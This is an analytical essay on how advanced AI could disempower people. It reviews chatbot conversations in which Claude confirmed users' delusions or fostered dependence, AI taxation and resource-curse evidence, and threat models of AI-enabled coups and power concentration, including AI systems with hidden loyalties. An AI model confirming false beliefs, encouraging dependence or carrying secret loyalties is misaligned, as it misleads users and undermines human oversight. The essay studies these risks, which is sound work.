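| Beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only its moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | A user lets it make decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

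Such cases are rare, but chatbots have many users, and 0.076 per cent of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5 per cent of those about health. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, the subject of about 40 per cent of all conversations.

Users mostly asked for this kind of help. Some asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them. Few objected to the answers. Some later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me".

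Users also gave these conversations better ratings than average. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but they stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. A company that trained its chatbot only to please customers might therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

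### How far the chatbot evidence goes

The rates are rough. The classifier came within one severity level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but there are only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level whenever the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate". When cases are rare, small errors can also change the rate a great deal. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two-thirds of the highest rate in the table.

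Other errors lower the count of actual harm. Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they missed anyone who regretted a decision later and never told Claude. They regard their figures as a minimum.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects cannot fully explain this, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. But different people may have started rating conversations, or users may have grown more willing to discuss their problems.

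The study concerns private decisions, so it provides only indirect evidence of humanity's influence over companies and governments. A programmer who accepted a thousand lines of AI-written code without reading them would probably not appear in the figures. Sharma and colleagues suggest that private decisions and this wider influence might be connected, because teams of people and AI will probably outperform people working alone before AI replaces people completely. If the people in those teams approve work that does not reflect their values, the economy could drift away from what people want while they still have jobs.

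### Telling disruption from lasting loss

Pay in jobs that AI cannot do, such as nursing and electrical work, would be especially informative. If it rises as AI spreads, Baumol's effect is working. If it falls while total output grows faster, displaced workers are probably crowding into those jobs. The fall might be temporary, since wages recover in Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario once investment catches up.

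| Evidence | Temporary disruption | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in jobs that AI cannot do | Recovers as investment catches up | Stays low while output keeps growing |
| Workers who lose jobs to AI | Find lasting work at similar pay | Move into jobs that AI soon takes over too |
| Adding a person to a team of AI systems | Improves the results | Makes no difference or makes them worse |
| People who rely on AI advice | Notice its mistakes and can decide without it | Accept its mistakes and struggle without it |
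| Organisations that withdraw AI from a decision | Manage with some delay and expense | Have nobody left who understands the work |

To gather evidence about judgement, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years. They could give an AI adviser to a randomly chosen half of a group of managers and plant occasional errors in its advice. After a year they could take the adviser away and compare the two halves' decisions. If the managers who had used it soon decided as well as the others, the adviser would have been a convenience they could give up. If they did not recover, their employers would find it harder to stop using the adviser, even after losing trust in it.

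## Whether governments will answer to citizens they do not need

If most people's work loses its value, their living standards and influence will depend heavily on what governments do for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to care less about people they no longer need, but Goldstein and Salib expect voters to make governments tax AI and share the proceeds. Much of the wider dispute depends on this disagreement, because public remedies for falling wages work only if governments still answer to their citizens.

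### Why rulers came to share power

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European rulers became more responsive to their subjects largely because they had to fight wars. Rulers needed money and soldiers, which their subjects resisted providing, so they often had to grant rights and representation in exchange. Kulveit and colleagues apply this argument to modern states, which also need educated workers and rely on most people to pay their taxes willingly. They point out that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later.

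Technology has changed this bargain before. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, gives an example from the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot fighters could have bronze weapons, and they dominated. Iron could equip whole armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth then became less concentrated.

Duvenaud applies the same reasoning to democracy in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation similarly describes liberal democracy as the by-product of a "contingent technological equilibrium" that AI will almost certainly change.

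This history helps explain why rulers granted rights, but rights can outlast the conditions that produced them. The United States, Britain and France ended conscription in the twentieth or early twenty-first century and kept holding elections, but their governments still needed volunteers for the army and taxes from workers. No democracy has yet had to survive after its government stopped needing people as soldiers or taxpaying workers.

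### The intelligence curse

According to *The Intelligence Curse*, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can affect who holds power by voting or threatening revolt. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of the first reason once AI can do people's work. For example, parents might still want human teachers, but a government that gained nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

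The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Like oil, advanced AI requires a great deal of capital, and a few companies and governments are likely to control it. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger because oil states still need some human workers and soldiers, and their oil may run out, so they have a reason to develop other industries.

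Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to provide similar shares elsewhere, Drago and Laine would take this as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

Resource income does not always lead governments to neglect their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s. Each then spent decades under one autocrat and later received a little over $8,000 per person in resource income. Oman built public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small group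 around the president kept the wealth, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog think that rulers share wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, a view fairly close to Goldstein and Salib's.

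### Whether AI profits would be like oil revenue

Goldstein and Salib object that the theory of rentier states does not apply to AI profits. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the theory in 1987. Beblawi required a rentier state's income to come from abroad: "The existence of an internal rent, even substantial, is not sufficient." He also required that only a small part of the population help to obtain it. A Gulf monarchy that owns its oil and sells it to foreigners meets both conditions.

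AI profits, by contrast, would come largely from the domestic economy and belong to citizens. The government would need those citizens to pay their taxes. Goldstein and Salib argue that owners who refused to pay, or threatened to stop production, would have the same kind of power over the government that workers have when they strike.

They are right about Beblawi's definition, but a government that taxed AI at home could still need very few people. If 1 per cent of citizens owned the AI industry, only that 1 per cent could cut off the government's revenue. These owners would also have less power than striking workers in one respect, because a government can seize a data centre and keep it running, especially if AI systems operate it, but cannot take a nurse's skills from her. Someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund cannot stop production.

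American companies also sell AI services abroad, so an American government that relied on taxes from those sales would resemble a rentier state more closely than one that taxed only domestic sales.

### What oil has done to democracy

The best available evidence on whether governments neglect people they do not need for revenue comes from oil states. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive, but mixed evidence about its effect on existing democracies.

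Ross tracked 104 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960, or at independence if that came later. By 2008, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic. Ross also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, because many oil states are in the Middle East and may have stayed autocratic for other reasons. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800 and allowing for changes that affected every country at once. They found no evidence that oil blocked democracy.

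Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the data and reached the same result for the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of developing countries' oil income. Governments then nationalised the industry and received far more of the money. According to Ross, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so.

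Ross's review is not neutral, because he is a party to this dispute. But Wright and colleagues also found that oil wealth deterred moves to democracy between 1980 and 2007, though not between 1947 and 1979. They showed that part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis had left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic.

Reverse causation, in which badly governed countries look harder for oil, is unlikely to explain the link between oil and bad government. Ross reports that companies invest about ten times as much per square kilometre in mining in rich democracies as in developing countries.

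An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Blora, a district in Indonesia, tested one possible mechanism, that people watch a government less closely when it does not tax them. Villagers prompted to think of public money as taxes monitored officials more closely, but those prompted to think of it as a windfall did not. If this applied to AI, people who lived on payments from the state might watch their government less closely than taxpayers do, though they would have more at stake.

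### What Norway can and cannot show

Established democracies have coped much better with oil. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that Norway, Canada and Denmark show no sign of a political resource curse. It adds that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Its examples include Venezuela, which has since lost its democracy.

Norway has saved its oil income in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Goldstein and Salib use Norway to show that a government can control a huge natural resource and still respond to its citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that Norway is hard to copy because it had been a stable democracy with an efficient and largely honest civil service for decades before it found oil. But today's rich democracies would also have established institutions in place before AI produced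 most of their income.

Norway is a weaker guide to a world without human work. If oil provides 30 per cent of the government's revenue, much of the rest comes from people who work and buy things. Norway also relies on human soldiers, police and officials. Its history shows that an established democracy can manage a large windfall, but not that it could remain a democracy if the government no longer needed its people.

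Even democracies that survive a windfall may become less responsive. Ross describes seven studies of regions within countries that hold at least partly competitive elections, including the United States, Brazil and India. In all seven, windfalls helped local officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, a 10 per cent increase in windfall-like payments to local governments raised corruption, as measured by random audits, by 10 to 12 percentage points.

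### What a tax on AI profits could do

Goldstein and Salib argue that voters would demand redistribution because they don't want to starve, and that job losses would affect most of the electorate instead of a small minority. Redistribution would also give companies a reason to keep serving human customers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that markets will serve AI systems instead of people, but people with enough money could still influence what AI-run companies produce.

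An invented example shows how much depends on the tax rate. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 5 goes to wages and 95 to AI profits. One per cent of people own all the AI, the other 99 per cent earn all the wages, and the government taxes profits and shares the revenue equally among everyone.

| Tax on AI profits | Income of the richest 1 per cent | Income of the other 99 per cent | Part of the 99 per cent's income that comes from the government |
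|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 5 | None |
| 5% | 90 | 10 | 48% |
| 40% | 57 | 43 | 88% |
| 80% | 20 | 80 | 94% |

If AI profits make up 95 per cent of output and 1 per cent of people own them, a 40 per cent tax shared equally would leave the other 99 per cent of people with about 43 per cent of all income. A 5 per cent tax would leave them with about 10 per cent. At the higher rate, almost nine-tenths of their income would depend on a law that a government could change, so they would have little power as customers unless they had enough power as voters to protect the tax.

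A small share need not mean poverty. If the economy grew tenfold, the 5 per cent tax would give the 99 per cent about 97 in total, almost as much as the entire economy produced before. They could be much richer than today and still have little influence over what companies made, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

Voters might hesitate if high taxes slowed growth. Suppose the economy grows by 10 per cent a year with the 5 per cent tax and 8 per cent a year with the 40 per cent tax. The higher tax leaves the 99 per cent better off for

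ln(42.6 / 9.7) / ln(1.10 / 1.08) ≈ 81 years.

Even if the higher tax cut annual growth from 10 to 8 per cent, it would leave the 99 per cent better off for about 81 years. By then, however, a rival country that started at the same size and chose the lower tax would have an economy more than four times as large. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that competition between states could therefore discourage them from taxing AI to pay for a universal income.

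In their interview with Forethought, Goldstein and Salib oppose taxes aimed specifically at AI, such as a tax on computing power. A tax on computing power makes every use of AI more expensive, including uses that earn almost no profit, whereas a general tax on profits takes more from the companies that gain most.

### Who would own the AI

If a single private company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib think voters would find it politically easy to regulate the company heavily, or to seize it and share its wealth. This would slow growth, but the arrangement could last because everyone else could outvote the small minority producing most of the wealth. As evidence, they point out that liberal societies have long taxed the highest earners at high rates.

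The historical evidence is less encouraging, since Scheve and Stasavage found that a wide franchise was not usually enough to produce very high taxes on the rich. An AI company could also spend its profits on lobbying or move its operations abroad.

Seizure also carries a political risk because it would give the government direct control of the income, as nationalisation did in the oil states where democracy later made less progress. Voters might seize the industry to protect themselves, but their government could then need taxpayers much less. A tax would leave ownership divided, though a government that lived mainly on taxes from a few companies might have a similar problem.

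Goldstein and Salib criticise Kulveit and colleagues for saying little about ownership. They describe four possibilities and suggest that democratic politics might work very differently in each. The table shows what each would probably mean for a government's revenue and for most people.

| Who owns the AI | Who could cut off the government's revenue | What would protect most people |
|---|---|---|
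| The government owns one dominant AGI | Almost nobody | Elections and courts |
| A handful of companies own similar AGIs and compete fiercely | The companies and their main owners | Votes, and low prices while competition lasts |
| Many people own cheap models that are nearly as good as the best | A large part of the population | Votes and their own income from AI |
| Billions of AI agents own themselves and sell their labour to buy energy and computing power | The AI agents | Votes and any other property people own |

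A government that owned the AI models would most resemble the oil monarchies, while broad ownership best fits Goldstein and Salib's argument that the state would still need its citizens. But if excellent models were cheap and common, their owners might earn very little from them. Most of the profit could go to the owners of scarcer things, such as chips, land and energy.

Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership, because people can use some of the money to buy shares, but this could be slow. In the example with a 40 per cent tax, suppose the 99 per cent save a tenth of their income and the owners save half of theirs. The 99 per cent then save 4.3 and the owners 28.5, so the 99 per cent can pay for only about 13 per cent of new investment. Giving people shares directly would spread ownership faster.

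People also need to be able to invest. Duvenaud complained to 80,000 Hours that an ordinary person could not buy shares directly in most of the big AI companies, which were privately owned at the time. Selling shares to the public removes that barrier, but people with no savings still cannot buy them.

### Why democratic leaders provide public goods

Goldstein and Salib find in selectorate theory a reason to expect elected leaders to serve the public even if they are selfish. The theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, assumes that leaders mainly want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs, such as just over half the voters in a democracy or a few generals in a dictatorship.

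Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. She can divide it among her essential supporters, or build flood defences worth $200 to every resident. With 1,000 essential supporters, she can give each of them $1 million. With 10 million, she can give each only $100, so the flood defences buy more support. In this example, the leader does better with flood defences whenever she needs more than

$1 billion / $200 = 5 million supporters.

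Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this incentive would weaken in the far future. It does not depend on voters having jobs, since an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. But the theory takes the size of the winning coalition as given. Millions of votes matter only if officials count them honestly and soldiers and police refuse to keep a defeated leader in office. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, the leader might need the support of only the few people who controlled the systems.

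The coalition could also stay large but no longer be mostly human. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI system had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power might be able to buy an election.

### Why elites accept elections

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model, which Goldstein and Salib also use, explains why a rich elite might give poor people the vote. The elite controls taxes, but the poor can revolt. When revolt is likely, the elite would rather share its wealth than risk losing everything. But the threat of revolt will pass, and the poor know that the elite can then break a promise to share.

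Suppose the economy produces 100 a year and the poor receive 20. A revolution would do great damage but leave the poor with 40 a year. They are able to revolt in only one year out of five. Even if the elite gave them the entire 100 in that year, they would receive only 20 in each of the other four, so their average income would be

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36.

If the poor can threaten revolt only one year in five, even giving them everything in that year raises their average income only to 36, less than the 40 they could get by revolting. To prevent a revolt, the elite therefore has to make a promise it cannot easily break. If everyone can vote and the majority sets taxes that give the poor 45 every year, the poor have no reason to revolt, and the elite keeps 55. Democracy makes the promise credible because taking the vote away usually requires broad consent or a coup.

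AI threatens the assumption that revolt could succeed. Suppose automated police reduce its chance of success to 10 per cent, and a failed revolt leaves the poor with 20 a year. Revolt is then worth only 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 a year on average. The elite could prevent it by giving the poor slightly more than 30 in the one dangerous year, so they would no longer need to offer them the vote.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that the threat of revolt will necessarily disappear. New technology could give ordinary people access to powerful weapons, so leaders might have more reason to fear them. But a government that feared its citizens might put them all under surveillance instead of sharing power.

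AI could also help people organise. Duvenaud calls truly helpful AI advisers the biggest reason for hope, but he told 80,000 Hours that governments might not let the public have them. A state could keep fully obedient systems for itself and give everyone else versions that refuse to help plan an effective protest.

Goldstein and Salib add that AI agents might have goals of their own, and that poor AI agents might want taxes and transfers too. A leader would then have to bargain with them, but humans would benefit only if the agents needed them as allies or cared about them.

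### If officials and soldiers were always loyal

Neither model explains what would keep elections binding if a leader no longer needed human officials and soldiers. Goldstein and Salib admitted to Forethought that loyal AI could make autocracy more competitive. This weakens their case that elections would continue to decide who governs, but not their argument that voters would tax AI as long as elections work.

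An autocrat who now spends a fifth of revenue on keeping supporters loyal could increase all other spending by a quarter if machines made those payments unnecessary. Autocrats also face a choice between educating people, which helps the economy, and keeping them too weak to rebel. If AI did the research and ran the factories, an autocrat could have economic growth without educating the public.

Democracies would keep some advantages. Voters can remove a leader whose policies are failing, while an autocrat may use excellent advisers to pursue a disastrous aim. But governments that ruined their people's lives usually weakened themselves too, because armies and economies needed healthy, skilled people. If that need disappears, a policy that is disastrous for the public may not make the state weaker than its rivals.

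The admission also depends on AI systems that reliably obey, which engineers do not yet know how to guarantee. An autocrat whose machines disobeyed would be in danger, but who benefited would depend on the machines' goals. Citizens would regain influence only if the machines, or the people who controlled them, had some reason to give it back.

Governments still need human officials and soldiers, who might refuse an unlawful order. Elected legislatures can therefore decide who may command automated forces before those forces can replace these people. Duvenaud pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if someone went on the radio today and claimed to be the new president, people could phone soldiers they knew and ask whether it was true. With a robot army, they would need some other way to find out who was in command.

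## Whether one power could come to dominate

*AGI and Lock-in*, the most detailed argument for value lock-in, starts from an institution that already has uncontested military and economic superiority. Goldstein and Salib object that no such institution has ever existed. They think the main question about lock-in is how one could arise, and that the paper does not address it. If AGI arrives in liberal democracies, they see no obvious path to a dominant institution, because elections, separated powers and individual rights stand in the way.

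Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a dominant institution only to show that lasting stability is feasible in at least one case, and they suggest that stability might require much less than that. They also point out that a world government has been technologically feasible only for a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. The most useful historical test of whether one power could come to dominate may be the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

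### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first atomic test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Some Americans wanted to use it while they could. Gentile writes that in American strategy after the war, the idea of attacking a threatening enemy before it could attack became widespread, although leaders were often cryptic about it.

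The nuclear monopoly gave the United States much less power than it might seem. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on the early Cold War, reports that the country had 2 nuclear warheads in 1945, 13 in 1947 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 it had only 30 to 35 bombers able to carry them, and assembling one bomb took 39 people nearly two days. In an air force mock attack in late 1948, no crew hit the target. The Soviet Union had about twice as many military personnel, and American officials believed it could overrun continental Europe in about six months.

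Soviet leaders were still cautious. Stalin gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, and his troops left Iran in 1946 after the Iranians sought American support. But in June 1948, despite the American nuclear monopoly, he cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, and he backed down only after American aircraft had supplied the city for months.

Goldstein and Salib are therefore right that even sole possession of the most powerful weapon in the world did not create a dominant institution. Their explanation fits the case less well, because the shortage of bombs and the size of the Soviet army made a first strike unattractive, and no election or court prevented one. Gentile adds that Americans also held a powerful ideal of never striking first. Democracy may have helped to sustain that ideal, but an ideal is weaker protection than a constitutional limit.

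The United States had a clearer lead after the Cold War. *Unrest Assured* quotes the political scientist William Wohlforth, who expected that no state would be able to challenge the United States "for many decades". Yet Russia and China kept their independence and their nuclear weapons. On a smaller scale, one state has sometimes conquered all its rivals. The kingdom of Qin defeated the last of six competing Chinese states in 221 BC, but its dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later.

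A country might use a small lead in AI to gain a larger one, because AGI could help it build factories and train scientists. A lead in nuclear weapons was different, since owning an atomic bomb did not help anyone do either.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson considers how this could happen without a war in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, one that starts 10 per cent larger stays 10 per cent larger. Davidson thinks AGI could make growth accelerate instead. Once AI systems and robots do the work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which then produce more output. In a simple model of this process, growth is proportional to the square of output *Y*:

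d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², which gives *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

An economy that is twice as large then grows at twice the percentage rate. The table shows two economies that start at 1.1 and 1, with *k* = 1.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's output as a multiple of follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

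If growth is proportional to the square of output, a 10 per cent lead becomes an elevenfold lead after 0.9 units of time, with most of the change coming at the end. The leader's output would become infinite shortly afterwards, so the formula can describe only a limited period before resources or technology run out. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

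Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely with one another, they would behave more like a single economy three times as large, and would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a country could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

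The leader might also have to give up some trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson imagines that a sudden break could temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A government might accept this if its economy would then double every few weeks, or it might separate from its rivals gradually.

Davidson finds copying a more convincing objection. The leader has to discover new technology, while others can buy it, steal it or reverse-engineer it. Much of the world's machinery and skilled labour is also outside the leading country. American AI systems would probably earn the most by advising, for example, German workers on how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but companies would lose revenue and many voters would dislike impoverishing friendly democracies. Davidson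 concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

Keeping discoveries secret might become easier over time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying will decline once AI systems do the research, because no human will know the important secrets. This would protect discoveries inside the laboratory better than products that customers can take apart.

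Davidson deliberately leaves out war, which could change the result. Suppose that, at the start of the example in the table, sabotage destroys a fifth of the leader's economy, reducing it from 1.1 to 0.88. After 0.9 units of time, the leader's output is 4.2 and its rival's is 10. Countries that expect to fall hopelessly behind therefore have a strong reason to attack data centres or power stations early. A country with 1 per cent of world output could still destroy its rival's cities if it had nuclear weapons and its rival had no reliable defence, so economic superiority would not be enough to make the leader a dominant institution.

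A bloc of countries could also split. If countries with 51 per cent of world output leave the rest behind, a majority within the bloc could later do the same to the other members. Countries that foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson replies that a common ideology might hold the bloc together, and that a single country could use its government to prevent a split.

Davidson also considers whether one company could accumulate more physical capital than the rest of the world. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery would pass that total in nine months if its machinery doubled every month, because nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. If it doubled once a year, as Davidson estimates for the period just after AGI, the company would need almost nine years. Its monopoly would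 probably not last that long, and governments would have time to intervene. Davidson later added that AI might already be well beyond AGI by then, which would make faster doubling more plausible.

### Seizing power inside a democracy

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. The danger grows if AI systems that obey only a few leaders replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help, if somebody builds secret loyalties into the systems, or if only a few people can use the most capable AI to plan strategy, design weapons and attack computer networks.

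A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose each person in a plot has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If the plot needs 50 people, the chance that nobody does so is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 per cent.

If a plot needs 50 people who each have a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, it stays secret only about 8 per cent of the time. If AI reduces the number to five, it stays secret about 77 per cent of the time.

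The plotters might not have to break the law openly. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi introduces, Hadshar points out that checks and balances developed over centuries among people working at human speed. A group with a huge, fast AI workforce might get around them, so that elections continued but mattered less and less.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for companies and governments. They argue that developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and let outside auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties. They also argue that several independent bodies should have access to the most powerful capabilities, and that no single official should control a large automated force. These measures are liberal in Goldstein and Salib's sense because they apply the separation of powers to AI.

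Sharing access also has drawbacks. *The coup that arrived early*, a LessWrong post, criticises Glasswing, a 2026 coalition of organisations that controls access to certain AI capabilities. The post accepts that the coalition's intentions appear genuine but argues that exclusive access is dangerous whatever the motive. A coalition is still safer than a single owner in one respect, because its members can report one another. Releasing the capabilities to everyone would end the exclusivity but would also give criminals access.

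The plotters of a successful coup would control only one country and would still have to overcome the others. Coups matter for worldwide dominance mainly because they could make a growth lead easier to exploit. Davidson notes that a group with obedient AI systems throughout the government and economy could stop the trade that lets other countries catch up. A coup in the leading AI country would therefore be far more dangerous than one elsewhere.

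### Agreeing to a permanent settlement

Countries might also create a dominant institution by consent. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. Goldstein and Salib reply that democracies promise their members that nobody will impose such a permanent settlement. They see no clear reason to prefer an almost unbreakable commitment when people can already bind themselves through contracts, legislation and elections, which vary in strength and duration.

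Rival states have a reason to fight that citizens of one country usually lack, because no court can make a powerful state keep its word. Suppose two countries share resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 and give the winner the remaining 80. Each country now has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 40 to each, and an equal split, worth 50, is better for both. But in ten years, the first country will have an 80 per cent chance of winning. War will then be worth 64 to it (0.8 × 80), so it will demand at least 64 and leave its rival with 36 or less. If the rival cares mainly about the long run, it does better by fighting now, which is worth 40 on average.

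Both countries would prefer a permanent equal split, but the first cannot credibly promise to accept one after it becomes stronger. An AGI-enforced treaty could make that promise credible. It would have to last a long time, since the weaker country would have the same reason to fight if the treaty were about to expire. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill similarly expects both sides to want some AGI-enforced treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid losses from war and economic conflict.

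This is a good reason for plural societies to sign narrow treaties about weapons, borders or the ownership of space, but a much weaker reason to settle questions of religion, family or government, on which they can disagree without fighting. A narrow treaty might also not stay narrow. MacAskill worries that the world could begin by enforcing a few minimal moral norms and gradually lock in many more.

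Countries came close to discussing such an arrangement after the Second World War. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for controlling nuclear technology made between July 1944 and June 1946. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented one of the last to the United Nations. Under his plan, violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto (OSTI, *International Control*). The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto and wanted countries to abolish atomic weapons before they set up an international authority (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

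AGI might have helped with the enforcement Baruch wanted, and perhaps with inspections, but it would not have removed the Soviet objection that negotiations were unfair while only one side had the bomb. A country behind in AI could make the same complaint, and the leading country might prefer to wait for a better deal. Countries are most likely to agree when none is sure who will win.

### Lasting division without a single ruler

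Values could also become fixed in a world with many rulers if territory is much easier to hold than to conquer, a condition called defence-dominance. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks the defenders' advantage could last indefinitely in space. If nobody can capture a settled star system, its owners can keep it for as long as they like, so the first division of the stars will strongly influence who has power from then on.

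That division could come surprisingly early. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a chance of more than one in three that AI will start improving itself explosively within ten years. If settlers may keep whatever they reach, the groups that are most powerful at the time will gain the most. An auction would favour the richest, and even a carefully designed scheme could rest on mistaken principles.

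Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. Davidson imagines a country that briefly produces 90 per cent of world output and claims 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Other countries could eventually copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy. A country with 60 per cent of output might not manage to claim nearly everything, because rivals would see the danger and might resist.

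A reader of MacAskill's summary objected, much as Hanson did, that competition between immortal institutions would keep changing which values prevailed. This objection is serious if attackers can win, but otherwise the institutions may remain in conflict indefinitely without eliminating one another. *AGI and Lock-in* describes similar conditions under which values might stop changing without a dominant institution: people stop ageing, there is nothing left to invent, anyone can give AI systems any goal, and AI systems with different goals are equally effective. No set of values would then have much of a competitive advantage.

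Against this stands Goldstein and Salib's argument that trade and invention would spread the resources of space beyond their first owners. Even small differences in growth can have large effects over time. Suppose one group owns 90 per cent of all wealth, which grows by 1 per cent a year, while another owns 10 per cent, which grows by 2 per cent because the group is more inventive. The second group catches up after

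ln 9 / ln(1.02 / 1.01) ≈ 223 years.

If a group with a tenth of all wealth grows by 2 per cent a year and the owners of the rest grow by 1 per cent, the smaller group catches up in about 223 years. That is very little time compared with the age of a star, so an unequal start need not decide the far future. The calculation assumes that the smaller group can keep finding better ways to use what it has, so it no longer holds once inventions run out. People could still trade star systems after that, but the sales would not make the sellers any poorer.

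Defence-dominance would also make it much harder to break up concentrated ownership by law. The Supreme Court could enforce its order against Standard Oil because the company's refineries were on American soil. An owner could ignore a court if nobody could invade its star system. Antitrust law could still work if governments kept control of the settlers' AI systems or limited ownership before anyone left. It would therefore depend heavily on rules made before settlement begins.

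### Concentration of AI in 2026

Nobody has a monopoly on advanced AI at present, but a few American companies do most of the leading work. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, identifies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. It puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

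Several companies are developing advanced AI, whereas in 1945 the American government itself owned the bomb. Competition between these companies makes it harder for any of them to outgrow the rest of the world, and gives foreign customers a choice of suppliers. But a government could gain a great deal of power by taking over a handful of firms.

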